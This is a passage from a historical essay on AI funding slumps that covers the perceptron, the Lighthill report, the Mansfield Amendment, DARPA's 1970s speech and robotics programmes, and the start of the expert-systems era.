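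By then, the two camps had very unequal funding. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his agency could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt never attracted such sums because he was not offering large practical benefits. Denicoff was also certain that Rosenblatt had failed to raise more money well before *Perceptrons* was published.

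Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, remembered it differently. In a 1971 tribute he said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants until the Mansfield Amendment, the 1969 law that restricted military funding of basic research, after which the money "melted like summer snow". The accounts may differ partly because the two men were counting different grants. O'Brien spoke of several agencies, and Rosenblatt also ran experiments on memory in rats. Both men could be right about the timing if Rosenblatt failed to get a larger budget in the mid-1960s and then lost much of what he had after 1969. Neither man blamed *Perceptrons*. Later writers may have blamed it because it was published in the same year as the law.

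Funders who wanted practical results did not always back sound proposals. Rosen recalled that a Defense Department backer supported Shakey in the hope that a robot could become a mechanical spy, which Rosen considered a foolish reason. Rosenblatt's Navy backers worried about usefulness and hardware, and neither Yovits nor Denicoff gave possible harm as a reason for limiting his funds. The military refused Rosenblatt a security clearance because of his links to the peace movement during the Korean War, but the Navy funded him anyway.

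### Were technical limits necessary for the slump?

Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar claim that formal limits were necessary for the AI winters. They support this with the proposition that if at least two of their three limits (representation, computation and statistics) apply together, a system must make errors that no training can remove, be infeasible to train, or lack any useful guarantee that it will work on new examples. They present the proposition as a way of organising known results and do not claim a new theorem.

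The argument is weaker than it looks, because each of the three failures nearly restates one of the three limits, so a single limit would be enough to produce a failure. It also shows only that limits lead to technical failures. Showing that the limits were necessary for a winter would require evidence that funding does not collapse without those limits, which is a question about funders.

The perceptron also fits the scheme only loosely, because the two limits applied to different networks. A network with one adjustable layer was easy to train on any task it could represent, but it could not represent parity without giving up its local design. Networks with more layers could represent far more, but nobody knew how to train them. The paper's theorem on the difficulty of training, published by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest in 1992, proves that finding exact weights for a network of just three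 threshold units is intractable in the worst case. This difficulty, like the combinatorial explosion, was the same in slumps and booms.

The paper's statistical limit has the same weakness. By the standard bounds, a network with 10,000 weights would need about 32 million labelled examples for a reliable guarantee, but later networks learned well without satisfying such bounds. The history better supports the more modest claim that the lack of a training method helped drive good researchers out, and that support returned after one appeared.

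### Whether the funders judged well

Refusing to fund a much larger perceptron was sensible in 1965. Three capable groups had tried and failed to train networks with several layers, and a larger machine with one adjustable layer would have had the same limits at greater cost. Yovits, who had backed Rosenblatt, thought such a machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

Treating the whole approach as finished was harder to justify. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a university course text, says the field lost over a decade of progress through that mistake. This may be right, but it assumes that more money would have produced a training method sooner, and Widrow's group had already worked hard on the problem. Denicoff doubted that larger grants would have made the difference. In his experience, a funding programme made 80 or 90 percent of its progress within a few years,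 and researchers always wanted one more year and one more million dollars.

Experts did not foresee the revival either. Papert recalled in *One AI or Many?* that late in 1985 he would not have believed that neural network research was about to attract attention outside the technical journals. Because experts can be so wrong about their own field, funders have good reason to keep a little money in approaches that look stuck, especially those that need a new idea rather than a bigger machine. This would have been cheap, since $1 million would have paid for at least twenty small projects at the Navy's rates.

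## The Lighthill report in Britain, 1971–1983

The best-known cuts to AI research in Britain followed a report by James Lighthill, a mathematician who had never worked in the field. Brian Flowers requested it in September 1971 as chairman of the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science. Popular accounts often say, wrongly, that Parliament ordered it. Lighthill finished the report in July 1972, and the council published it the next year with comments by four other scientists. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reprints the whole volume.

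### A personal review for the chairman

Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was an authority on fluid flow. He described his report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and correspondence. His papers, which the historian Agar used as evidence in *What is science for?* (2020), include an expenses estimate for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day, or £491.40 in all.

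The council said it wanted an outsider's unbiased opinion, but Agar shows that it gave Lighthill a steer beforehand. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, calls this "quite a strong" steer and suggests that the council was worried about money. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres of British AI, were both pressing for expensive American computers.

In June 1972 the council had already published a review by its own computing committee that singled out machine intelligence for more support. Michie (1990), in *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, says that Flowers read a draft of that review and then commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis. Donald Michie was not a neutral source, since he had founded the Edinburgh group and lost most from the report. But if he is right about the sequence, official policy was heading towards growth when Flowers commissioned Lighthill. In machine translation,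 by contrast, American spending had begun to fall before the ALPAC report.

Michie's laboratory was also in trouble. In 1967 the psychologist Richard Gregory and the chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins had joined him from Cambridge. Michie wanted to learn how to design intelligent robots, while the newcomers wanted to use computers to understand the mind, and the groups competed for computer equipment. Gregory, who had handled much of the administration, left in 1970, which started a further argument over who should do it. Jim Howe, who took over Gregory's group and later ran the whole department, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that the council knew of the discord and invited Lighthill in response.

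### Automation, the brain and the bridge

Lighthill sorted AI research by purpose into three categories, A, B and C. A stood for advanced automation, which aimed to replace people at particular tasks such as reading print, assembling products or guiding missiles. C stood for computer-based studies of the central nervous system, in which researchers built models of brain processes and compared them with experiments. B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, so the term covered chess programs and puzzle solvers as well as machines with cameras and hands.

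Michie had drawn almost the same map in his 1964 survey of British computing. Agar found that the survey showed the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have copied this picture, directly or indirectly.

Lighthill reported disappointments in all three areas. He called large spending on the recognition of ordinary speech "wholly wasted", and he cited the ALPAC report on the failure of machine translation. Speech recognition and machine translation both belonged to automation, which he still supported. Poor results alone therefore cannot explain why he condemned only the bridge area.

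His main reason was that automation and brain research each had a clear aim, so a funder could judge the work against it. In his view the bridge had no such aim and could be justified only by its contributions to the other two areas, which he thought were small. Without a working bridge, there was no single field of AI to support. Automation could join control engineering, and brain research could join psychology and neurobiology.

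This argument fails if the general study of intelligence is worth funding for its own sake. Lighthill did not allow for that possibility, whereas the ALPAC committee had still supported computational linguistics as a science.

### Combinatorial explosion on a table top

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. The problem can be seen in the simplified world of blocks on a table that many AI programs of the time worked in. Suppose a program has to find a particular arrangement of blocks, and the position of each tower on the table does not matter. Three different blocks allow 13 arrangements: six towers of three, six towers of two with the third block beside them, and one with all three blocks on the table. The number grows very fast as blocks are added.

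| Blocks | Possible arrangements | Time to check them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | far less than a second |
| 5 | 501 | far less than a second |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 59 seconds |
| 15 | about 66 trillion | about two years |

A computer a thousand times faster could manage only 17 blocks in the same two years. Lighthill made this point about theorem-proving programs, where the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out the gains from better computers.

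A program that uses some knowledge of blocks can avoid the search. It puts every block on the table and then builds the required towers from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most 28 moves for 15 blocks, though a shorter plan may exist.

Lighthill agreed that such short cuts worked, but he saw them as a setback for the larger ambitions of AI because a human had to supply the knowledge, and knowledge of one subject did not carry over to another. Knowing to clear the table first, for example, does not help with chess or chemistry. He praised DENDRAL, the Stanford chemistry program, because its makers had studied one narrow problem in great detail.

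The hardest case for Lighthill's argument was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that carried out orders and answered questions in English about blocks on a table. Lighthill called Winograd's thesis exceptionally good and devoted a postscript to it. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider subject.

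Lighthill was right about blind search, but he had no proof that better shortcuts would fail too. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex and one of the four commentators, answered that nobody could yet know how well they would work. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who largely agreed with Lighthill, named one general principle that researchers had already found. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael had proved that a search guided by estimates of the remaining distance is sure to find the shortest route if the estimates are never too high. Needham doubted that there were many more to find.

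Later results supported parts of both positions. Lam (1990), a retired civil servant, reviewed the predictions in *Lighthill 17 years on* and found that programs confined to a narrow subject had indeed done best. He also thought Lighthill had underestimated how much specialist knowledge could reduce a search. Jackson, in *Reply to Lam*, objected to counting these programs as a success for automation alone, since the rule-based methods behind them had very mixed origins.

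### The replies and the televised debate

Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic" research. He wrote that its aim was to find the mechanisms that could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were economical or used by any animal. He also listed what it had already produced, including new programming languages and methods for interpreting pictures. This was a good answer to the claim that the bridge had no purpose. Needham disputed the list because several of the techniques were older than AI or came from other parts of computing. He had met one of Sutherland's "recent" insights about language sixteen years earlier, and it was not new then.

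Sutherland also weakened the case for spending. He thought that much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that Britain had too few first-class researchers to make good use of, say, £1 million at once. He recommended sending young scientists to the United States, buying a suitable American computer and supporting good individuals for five to seven years. A council that rejected Lighthill's theory entirely could still have used these views to justify a small budget. Michie objected to the verdict on British work and referred readers to a favourable assessment by Nils Nilsson, a leading American researcher.

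In his own reply, Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers use wind tunnels to test theories of airflow, but the link between aircraft design and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not "building wind tunnels". He argued that AI needed an equivalent theory of intelligence and that robots were equipment for testing it. The comparison explains well why someone might build a machine that does nothing useful. But Michie was asking the council to fund a science whose theory, he conceded, was still primitive.

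Michie also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans, though the report's acknowledgements named several of them. The archive partly supports him, since the people Agar names from Lighthill's list of contacts all worked in Britain. His accounts of Lighthill's visit to Edinburgh are less reliable. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but did not want anyone to run or explain it.

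Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill against his colleague. He thought the main scientific value of AI was in explaining human thought, and he called this kind of work "cognitive science". However, he had some sympathy with Sutherland's defence of basic research.

In 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London under the title *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. The BBC broadcast it in June, according to AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017). Michie, Gregory and John McCarthy of Stanford opposed Lighthill. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), begin with the same claim as Sutherland's reply, that AI studies intellectual mechanisms separately from their uses and from brains.

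In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalls an exchange that the BBC left out of the broadcast. He defended slow progress in AI by pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on turbulence, replied that it was time to give up on that too. Other researchers kept studying turbulence and made considerable advances. If McCarthy remembered correctly, Lighthill was consistent, but following his advice would have ended a productive line of research in his own field.

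McCarthy, one of the report's strongest opponents, also wrote the most candid of the replies, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He accused Lighthill of overlooking the field's central problem, how to represent knowledge of the world in a program. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, although some had been too optimistic about overcoming it. He also complained that too many of his colleagues' papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of general schemes for intelligence had published predictions that failed. He asked them to express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

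### What Britain lost and what it kept

The clearest loss was Edinburgh's robot, Freddy, which by 1973 could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Michie dates the end of the project to February 1973, after the report had circulated privately in government but before it was published. Trained researchers then left for jobs abroad because they could not find funding in Britain.

In 1974 a university committee recommended keeping AI research at Edinburgh but reorganising it. The university merged most of the groups into one Department of Artificial Intelligence and put Michie in a separate unit. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. By the early 1980s the department had only four academic staff, but the cuts were not the only reason. Two of its researchers, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, had moved in 1979 to the university's computer science department, where they continued to work on the theory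 of computation.

Nobody who describes these events says how much money was cut. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly", and Michie writes of a "wholesale shut-down". In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Bundy, who had joined Edinburgh in 1971, remembers a drastic reduction in Britain and across the world, whereas McCarthy thought the report did little harm outside Britain. The losses that Michie and Howe describe in detail were all at Edinburgh, and there is much less evidence about other universities.

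British AI research continued after the report, contrary to the frequent claim that the report led to its "complete dismantling". Edinburgh's new department continued research on automated reasoning, models of thought and children's learning. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog there, a logic-based programming language later used around the world. The department began teaching undergraduates in 1974–75 and offered its first joint degree by 1982. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex and went on to do important work on computer vision.

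In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, Lighthill went further and claimed that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He suggested asking the university's principal, who he said would confirm this.

Lighthill's claim is partly true. Ending the quarrel probably helped those who stayed, and their work on logic was outstanding. But that work grew out of a group that existed before the report, and the department had only four academics. The robot researchers who had to emigrate gained nothing from the reorganisation.

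The Lighthill report was a personal opinion. Its published text contains no costed recommendations and leaves out Lighthill's specific comments on British projects. Lam, who had sat on a government research board, explained how it could still have such an effect by comparing the board to a jury. Members who did not know what to think were grateful when anyone expressed a strong view, and soon adopted it. He thought the report most influenced people who had not read it. In *A Rejoinder* he added that nobody can test whether British AI would have thrived without the report.

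### Which motives mattered

Agar's explanation is that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. The report fits this well. Lighthill predicted that each part of AI would succeed to the extent that it joined the field where it was applied, and he wrote approvingly of a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly.

Concern for usefulness alone does not explain why the council ended the Freddy project at Edinburgh just as it began to work. Freddy was an assembly robot, and Michie and Howe had founded a company in 1969 to sell the laboratory's programming language. A council that cared only about practical results might have told Michie to find an industrial partner instead.

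The dispute at Edinburgh helps explain why the council wanted a review and why Michie's group suffered most. Lighthill approached Alan Cook, among others. Cook was a professor about to leave Edinburgh for Cambridge, and Agar suspects that he could speak particularly frankly. Lighthill's satisfaction in 1982 at Michie's removal also suggests that personalities mattered. The price of American computers made the decision more urgent, since the council had to give some answer even to put off such a large purchase.

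AI's unmet promises made Lighthill's conclusions easier to accept. In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him that machines might match human intelligence in the 1980s and exceed it by 2000. He quoted these forecasts as a reason to compare earlier ones with results. His best argument was about technical limits, but these applied equally to American laboratories and to the automation research he wanted to keep. Most likely, the quarrel and the request for computers triggered the review, and Lighthill's standard of usefulness decided which research would lose support. Few people then defended that research, because confidence in AI's promises had fallen. Throughout, the council was being careful with money.

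Danger from AI played no part in Lighthill's case for cuts. He mentioned Frankenstein only to explain why people find robots fascinating, and he treated predictions that machines would become cleverer than humans as an exaggeration, not a threat. He called military achievements in guided missiles and codebreaking "remarkable". He used his one example of a safety check to show how well conventional engineering worked. The Air Registration Board had certified an automatic landing system for aircraft only after seeing convincing evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million times.

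One commentator, Longuet-Higgins, did warn that if advanced automation ignored cognitive science, its results were "more than likely to inflict multiple injuries on human society". But his warning was about automation, which Lighthill wanted to continue, and he used it to argue for funding more research on thought, including some of the work that Lighthill had condemned.

### The reassessment and the Alvey programme

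In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI again for the council, by then called the Science and Engineering Research Council. Lighthill had thanked both men in his own report, and Needham had publicly agreed with it. Even so, they recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill's standard had not changed in ten years. In his letter about Edinburgh, part of the correspondence that followed the review, he complained that some people wanted AI to dabble in the neurosciences at the expense of British industry.

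Funding was already returning. According to Chilton Computing, a council meeting in September 1982 had reviewed "intelligent knowledge-based systems", and its findings became part of the Alvey programme. This government programme began in 1983, partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, and paid companies and universities to work together on information technology. By then, successful expert systems had made AI look useful. Michie believed that officials chose the term "intelligent knowledge-based systems" to avoid the words "artificial intelligence", and that machine learning research suffered because it did not fit the new term.

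The programme's official reviewer, whom Lam quotes, estimated that it added 150 to 200 professional staff to academic AI research. The Edinburgh department grew from four academic staff to fifteen. Robotics was one of the four areas that grew, and its projects included automated assembly, which Freddy had performed in 1973.

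## The Pentagon's change of policy and the disputed slump of the 1970s

In 1969 the US Congress changed the rules for ARPA, the Pentagon agency that was AI's main sponsor. This was four years before Britain published the Lighthill report, after which, in the standard account, American sponsors turned against AI. In the decade after the change, ARPA asked AI researchers for practical military results and ended some of their best-known projects. Historians disagree about whether this amounted to an AI winter.

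### Large grants with few conditions

ARPA's computing office opened in 1962 under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who believed that people and computers would soon think together as partners. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describes an office of a few managers who knew the leading researchers personally and could approve a proposal in weeks or even days. The office was supposed to find good ideas, which other parts of the Pentagon paid to turn into equipment. Its managers expected most projects to fail.

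ARPA asked for very little in writing. Allen Newell recalled that once ARPA had paid, "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with". *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) reports that Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford remembered the proposals of the 1960s as "little more than a handshake". The arrangement was also rather cosy. People joked that the MAC in MIT's Project MAC stood for "More Assets for Cambridge". Licklider worked on the project's proposal with a former MIT colleague, apparently reviewed it alone, and later returned to MIT to run the project.

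The results were good enough that few people complained. The same office paid for early work on computer graphics, on sharing one computer among many users, and on the network that became the Internet. AI took longer to produce useful results. Its researchers were also more vulnerable than they realised, because a laboratory that had never agreed on goals with its sponsor could not show a new director that it had met them.

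### The forecasts of 1958

In 1958, Newell and Herbert Simon made the best-known promises of the period, ten-year forecasts about chess, mathematics and music. They also said, in a statement Garvey quotes, that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". They expected the range of problems these machines could handle to match that of the human mind "in a visible future".

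When the mathematician Richard Bellman objected that this was not scientific writing, they replied that responsible scientists had a duty to make such forecasts. They compared themselves favourably with Nostradamus and said they wanted "intellectual leaders in our society" to attend to developments only a decade away. The reply has some merit, because if they had been right about the dates, staying silent would have been worse than sounding immodest. But it did not answer Bellman's complaint that they had not given the evidence a scientific claim needs.

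Simon was no more careful in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be technically able to do every human job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. He expected more people to work as elephant drivers and wheelbarrow pushers, and fewer as scientists and executives.

Garvey credits Simon and Newell's 1958 forecasts with persuading ARPA to fund AI. The forecasts may have helped, but ARPA's computing office opened four years later, and its first director, Licklider, had his own reasons to fund AI. He argued in 1964 that it was a key to advanced systems for military command. He would probably have paid for some AI research even without the forecasts.

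### The Mansfield Amendment

Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment to the defense authorisation act for 1970, which changed ARPA's terms, took effect on 19 November 1969. It barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a "direct and apparent" relationship to a specific military function or operation.

Accounts of the amendment differ. The National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999) quotes the test as "direct or apparent", which would have been easier to meet than the statute's actual wording, "direct and apparent". *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999), another chapter of the same National Research Council history, quotes it correctly. Roland calls the amendment a ban on basic research, but the Pentagon could still fund basic research that had a clear military use. Haigh, in his Communications of the ACM column on the first winter, dates the law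 to 1973. But the 91st Congress, which sat from 1969 to the start of 1971, passed it as Public Law 91-121. The agency added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA in 1972.

Congress replaced the strict wording after only a year (Roland says, less exactly, that Congress repealed it). Under the looser test in the next year's act, a project needed only a potential relationship to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. However, the Pentagon had already changed its own procedures, and it kept the new ones.

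Mansfield was worried about the armed forces, not about computers. He thought the Pentagon was out of control, as its policies in Vietnam seemed to show, and that Congress could limit its power by confining it to its main business. Civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation existed to pay for basic science. Students were protesting against military research, and Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT worked behind locked doors and barricades. Minsky thought Defense Department money was less corrupting than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been.

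All of this was caution of a sort about harm, but the harm was military influence over universities. Some members of Congress later questioned AI in particular. According to the National Research Council, they objected mainly to research on playing chess and checkers, which suggests they thought such work frivolous.

Some managers expected the amendment only to make them rewrite project descriptions with more emphasis on applications, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office from 1969 to 1973, remembered a larger effect. He had to produce a lot of paperwork and add development work to the research to make the combined programme easier to defend. In his submissions to Congress on AI, he stressed its possible impact and left out the theory. The Pentagon also passed several of its basic computing programmes to the National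 Science Foundation.

Roberts had also made AI easier to question by turning it into a formal programme with its own budget line, which officials and politicians could examine. Under Licklider, much of the money for AI had been part of larger projects. The tightening therefore had a second source inside ARPA, the ordinary administration of an office that had grown.

### Heilmeier's questions

George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer from the electronics company RCA, directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He asked six questions about every proposal, including what was new in it, how to measure success and what "mid-term exams" would show progress. He read the agency's contracting documents himself and often decided that AI projects were too vague to fund.

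A group of AI researchers went to see Heilmeier. By his account, they said his job was to give money to good people without asking questions, and he called that irresponsible. He later said they had wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". His account favors him, but it agrees well with what Newell, who was on the researchers' side, remembered of the 1960s.

Roland reports that about 60 percent of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40 percent to applied research at the start of the 1970s, and that these shares roughly reversed under Heilmeier. The National Research Council, however, reports that applied work already took more than half of the budget in the early 1970s. If the Council is right, Heilmeier pushed hard in a direction the office was already taking.

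He supported some AI work, including computers specially designed for Lisp, the main programming language of AI, and a simulated Navy command centre for testing new software. But he objected that researchers would not say what they expected to achieve. This was unusually direct caution from a funder, and it might have arisen even if nobody had made a forecast in 1958.

### The robot that was "too scary"

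The clearest case of lost funding was Shakey, the mobile robot that Charles Rosen's group had built at the Stanford Research Institute. Shakey could take a typed instruction, make a plan, and move around obstacles. DARPA stopped paying for it in 1974 or 1975. The Pentagon had set up a panel after the Lighthill report, and the panel had raised similar doubts about AI. According to one historian cited by the National Research Council, the two reports led DARPA to move money away from robotics. But Saul Amarel, who later ran the computing office, maintained that the British report had no effect in the United States.

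Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey, suggested another motive in a 1989 interview that Skinner quotes. He had the impression that officials thought military robots were decades away, but also "a little too scary to be supporting". They did not want to tell Congress that they were building robots that would act on their own. They wanted people to stay in control, and they asked the group to work on programs that would advise a commander, who would then decide.

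This evidence comes closer than any other on American AI funding in the 1970s to showing a fear of harm, but it is weak. Nilsson was writing about fifteen years later about how other people had felt, and he pointed out that the two attitudes contradicted each other, since a robot so far in the future could hardly be frightening. The people he described may have feared awkward questions in Congress more than they feared robots.

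DARPA probably had no general fear of autonomous machines, because its other plans included autonomous weapons that it advertised to Congress. Its statement to Congress for fiscal year 1978 invited members to "ponder the consequences" of weapons that could wait for tanks and missile sites to appear, then find and destroy them without anyone marking the target.

The work on Shakey also continued in disguise. The group reused much of the software in a program that told an apprentice technician what to do next when repairing equipment. Nilsson said they still thought of it as robotics, with "the muscles of the apprentice technician" in place of Shakey's motors. Any unease officials had about robots did more to change the form of the research than to stop it.

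### The speech programme

The Speech Understanding Research programme shows more clearly how DARPA judged results. Roberts began it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John Pierce, who had also led the ALPAC inquiry into machine translation. In a 1969 letter to a journal, Pierce had complained of "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who believed that machines could follow continuous speech.

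The target was a vocabulary of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room. Five main groups took part. Carnegie Mellon University produced two quite different kinds of system. In one, Hearsay-II, separate modules each contributed one sort of knowledge and exchanged their conclusions through a shared store called a blackboard.

The other line of work, which led from a program called Dragon to Harpy, relied on statistics. Dragon compared the recorded sound with a dictionary of how words sound, then weighted each match by how probable the word was after the one or two words before it. If a sound fitted "four" and "for" equally well, the program would rank "four" higher after "page", because that pair is more common. It needed no grammar rules or knowledge of the subject. Most AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon considered this approach outside their field.

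Harpy came closest to the targets when the groups demonstrated their systems in 1976. DARPA told Congress that the best system got the meaning of more than 90 percent of sentences right with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. DARPA called this the first successful recognition of continuous sentences rather than single words. But the system took twenty times as long to process a sentence as a person took to say it.

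This was a success, or close to one, by the original targets. But nobody had settled the details of the test, so some DARPA managers could still call the programme a failure, and the agency dropped the second phase. Roland likewise writes that Heilmeier cut speech funding because the work missed its benchmarks. But the agency's statement to Congress while Heilmeier was director listed the programme as completed and left the armed services and industry to make the system fast and cheap. The agency was asking for a larger budget, so it had an obvious reason to describe a programme it had ended as completed.

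Licklider, who ran the computing office again in 1974 and 1975, gave the most convincing explanation. He said that the programme met its main objectives but didn't produce "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". The advisers had recommended modest targets in 1971 because they thought these were achievable. By 1976 the sponsor wanted something a commander could use, but the researchers had built a slow program that needed a quiet room. Their modest claims did not protect them, because the sponsor had changed its standard while they worked.

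DARPA spent $5.8 million on speech processing in fiscal year 1976, which began in July 1975, so it cannot have cancelled the programme in 1974, as is often said. It also told Congress that the breakthrough had come within the past year. In 1976 it refused to fund a follow-on, but it did not stop the original project early. The wrong date may come from Shakey, which did lose its funding around 1974.

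Later events support both sides of the argument. Two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, James and Janet Baker, founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released dictation software that ran on ordinary computers and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA was right that a useful product was not close in 1976, but the approach was sound, and IBM had kept funding it.

### What the budgets show

DARPA's statement to Congress also gives figures, in millions of dollars, for its main lines of AI research. The figures after 1976 are advance estimates.

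| Budget line | 1976, actual | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent systems | 8.0 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Image understanding | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Speech processing | 5.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| All three | 17.1 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 14.0 |
| Share of DARPA's whole budget | 8.0% | 6.5% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

The three budget lines together were due to fall by 18 percent in three years. With inflation, which the agency put at about 7 percent a year, the money would have bought a third less. Meanwhile, DARPA's total budget was due to grow by half, from $214 million to $322 million, so the agency was not simply short of money. The end of the speech programme accounts for more than the whole drop between 1976 and 1977, because the line for intelligent systems rose by about $1 million.

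These figures probably leave out some AI work. DARPA was also trying to use machine intelligence to read Morse code and detect submarines, and its command research included programs that answered questions in ordinary English. Some of the money may have moved to such projects when Heilmeier asked for practical applications.

The table starts after most of the supposed cuts, but an older figure limits how large they could have been. The National Research Council puts the computing office's entire 1970 budget at $23 million. If all of it had gone to AI, the fall to $17.1 million by 1976 would have been about a quarter. Prices rose by almost half over the same period, so the fall in real terms would have been about 50 percent.

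AI cannot have received all the money, because the office was also paying for a supercomputer and a computer network. At Project MAC, AI's share had been about a third. If its share across the whole office was around half, AI funding in 1976 was worth roughly the same as in 1970. These two figures would also fit a rise in the early 1970s followed by a sharp fall around 1974, but not a general and lasting collapse.

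Pentagon funding for mathematics and computer science as a whole also fell, reaching a two-decade low in 1975. Robert Fossum, a later director of DARPA, told Congress that the agency's total funding, adjusted for inflation, had fallen steadily from 1970 to 1976. Disappointment with AI can't explain that decline, which also affected research on lasers and submarines, but it may help explain why AI's share kept shrinking when the agency's budget recovered.

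### Moravec's recollection

Feigenbaum called the period when ARPA cut researchers' contracts "the end of Eden and the beginning of the real world". The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who described colleagues promising more in each proposal than in the last, thought the cuts were a punishment. Garvey quotes him as saying that officials realised researchers had misled them and decided that some of these people "were going to be taught a lesson".

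Moravec's account is one insider's recollection, published about twenty years after the events. He was a young researcher at the time and was reporting the motives of officials. Some contracts did shrink badly. John McCarthy's 1977 letter shows ARPA offering a Stanford project about a third of what he had budgeted. That was a painful cut, but much less severe than the one Moravec remembered, which reduced $2 million contracts to "almost nothing."

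His account of how promises grew is plausible, but it fits the 1970s better than the 1960s. Researchers who were funded through informal agreements had little need to exaggerate in proposals. That need grew much stronger after 1969, when Roberts was telling Congress about the possible impact of AI and every project had to have a military purpose. The demand for useful results may therefore have encouraged the inflated promises that later disappointed DARPA, in which case the agency's own caution was partly responsible for the correction that followed.

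### Was there a first winter?

Haigh's main evidence against a first winter is the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, near the end of the supposed winter, it had 3,500. Its membership grew by about 23 percent a year from 1973 to 1978, faster than in the four years before. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

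Haigh also finds that books in English used the phrase "artificial intelligence" more and more often through the 1970s. That growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period most histories call a golden age. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference of 1977, and American researchers founded a national association for the field in 1979. He suspects that enrolment in AI courses and the number of publications also grew steadily.

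This is good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but much weaker evidence about funding, because joining SIGART was cheap and a student or a bank programmer could do it without a grant. Interest and funding diverged the other way in the 1980s, when attendance at AI conferences fell after 1986 while federal funding for AI, including DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, rose for another two years.

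Haigh allows that researchers at the few laboratories that depended on DARPA may have suffered while the rest of the field grew. Four of those laboratories, at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute, still dominated the programme of the 1977 conference.

The growth that Haigh describes could have made researchers feel poorer. If DARPA's total spending on AI had stayed level from 1973 to 1978, spending per SIGART member would have fallen by almost two-thirds, even before inflation. Most members never expected money from DARPA, so this overstates the effect. But the big laboratories were training graduates who went on to start groups elsewhere and needed their own grants.

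Calling the 1970s an AI winter is therefore misleading for the United States, since a winter implies a fall in interest as well as in funding. Funding probably did slump at a few favoured laboratories, though the cuts varied between projects and were worst in robotics and speech. The size of the slump is still uncertain. Measuring it would require figures for the agency's AI spending in each year from 1970 to 1975, and for AI funding from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health in the same years.

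## Expert systems and Lisp machines, 1980–1993

When ARPA stopped funding the robot Shakey, Peter Hart, who had worked on it, moved to expert systems. He worked on PROSPECTOR, a program that advised on where to drill for minerals, then ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger. In 1983 he co-founded a company to build expert systems for other firms. Hart recalled, in a quote given by Haigh, that a new expert-systems company seemed to appear every week. By the early 1990s many of them had failed or changed their business.

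The market for expert systems collapsed because most customers could not afford to maintain them. Lisp machines, the special computers that ran many of these systems, lost their market to cheaper general-purpose computers.

### How XCON configured a computer

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built its VAX computers to order. A typical machine had about 90 components, such as cabinets, disk drives and cables, chosen from a range of 420. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together, so technical editors had to check them. The checks slowed production, and DEC had repeatedly failed to automate them.

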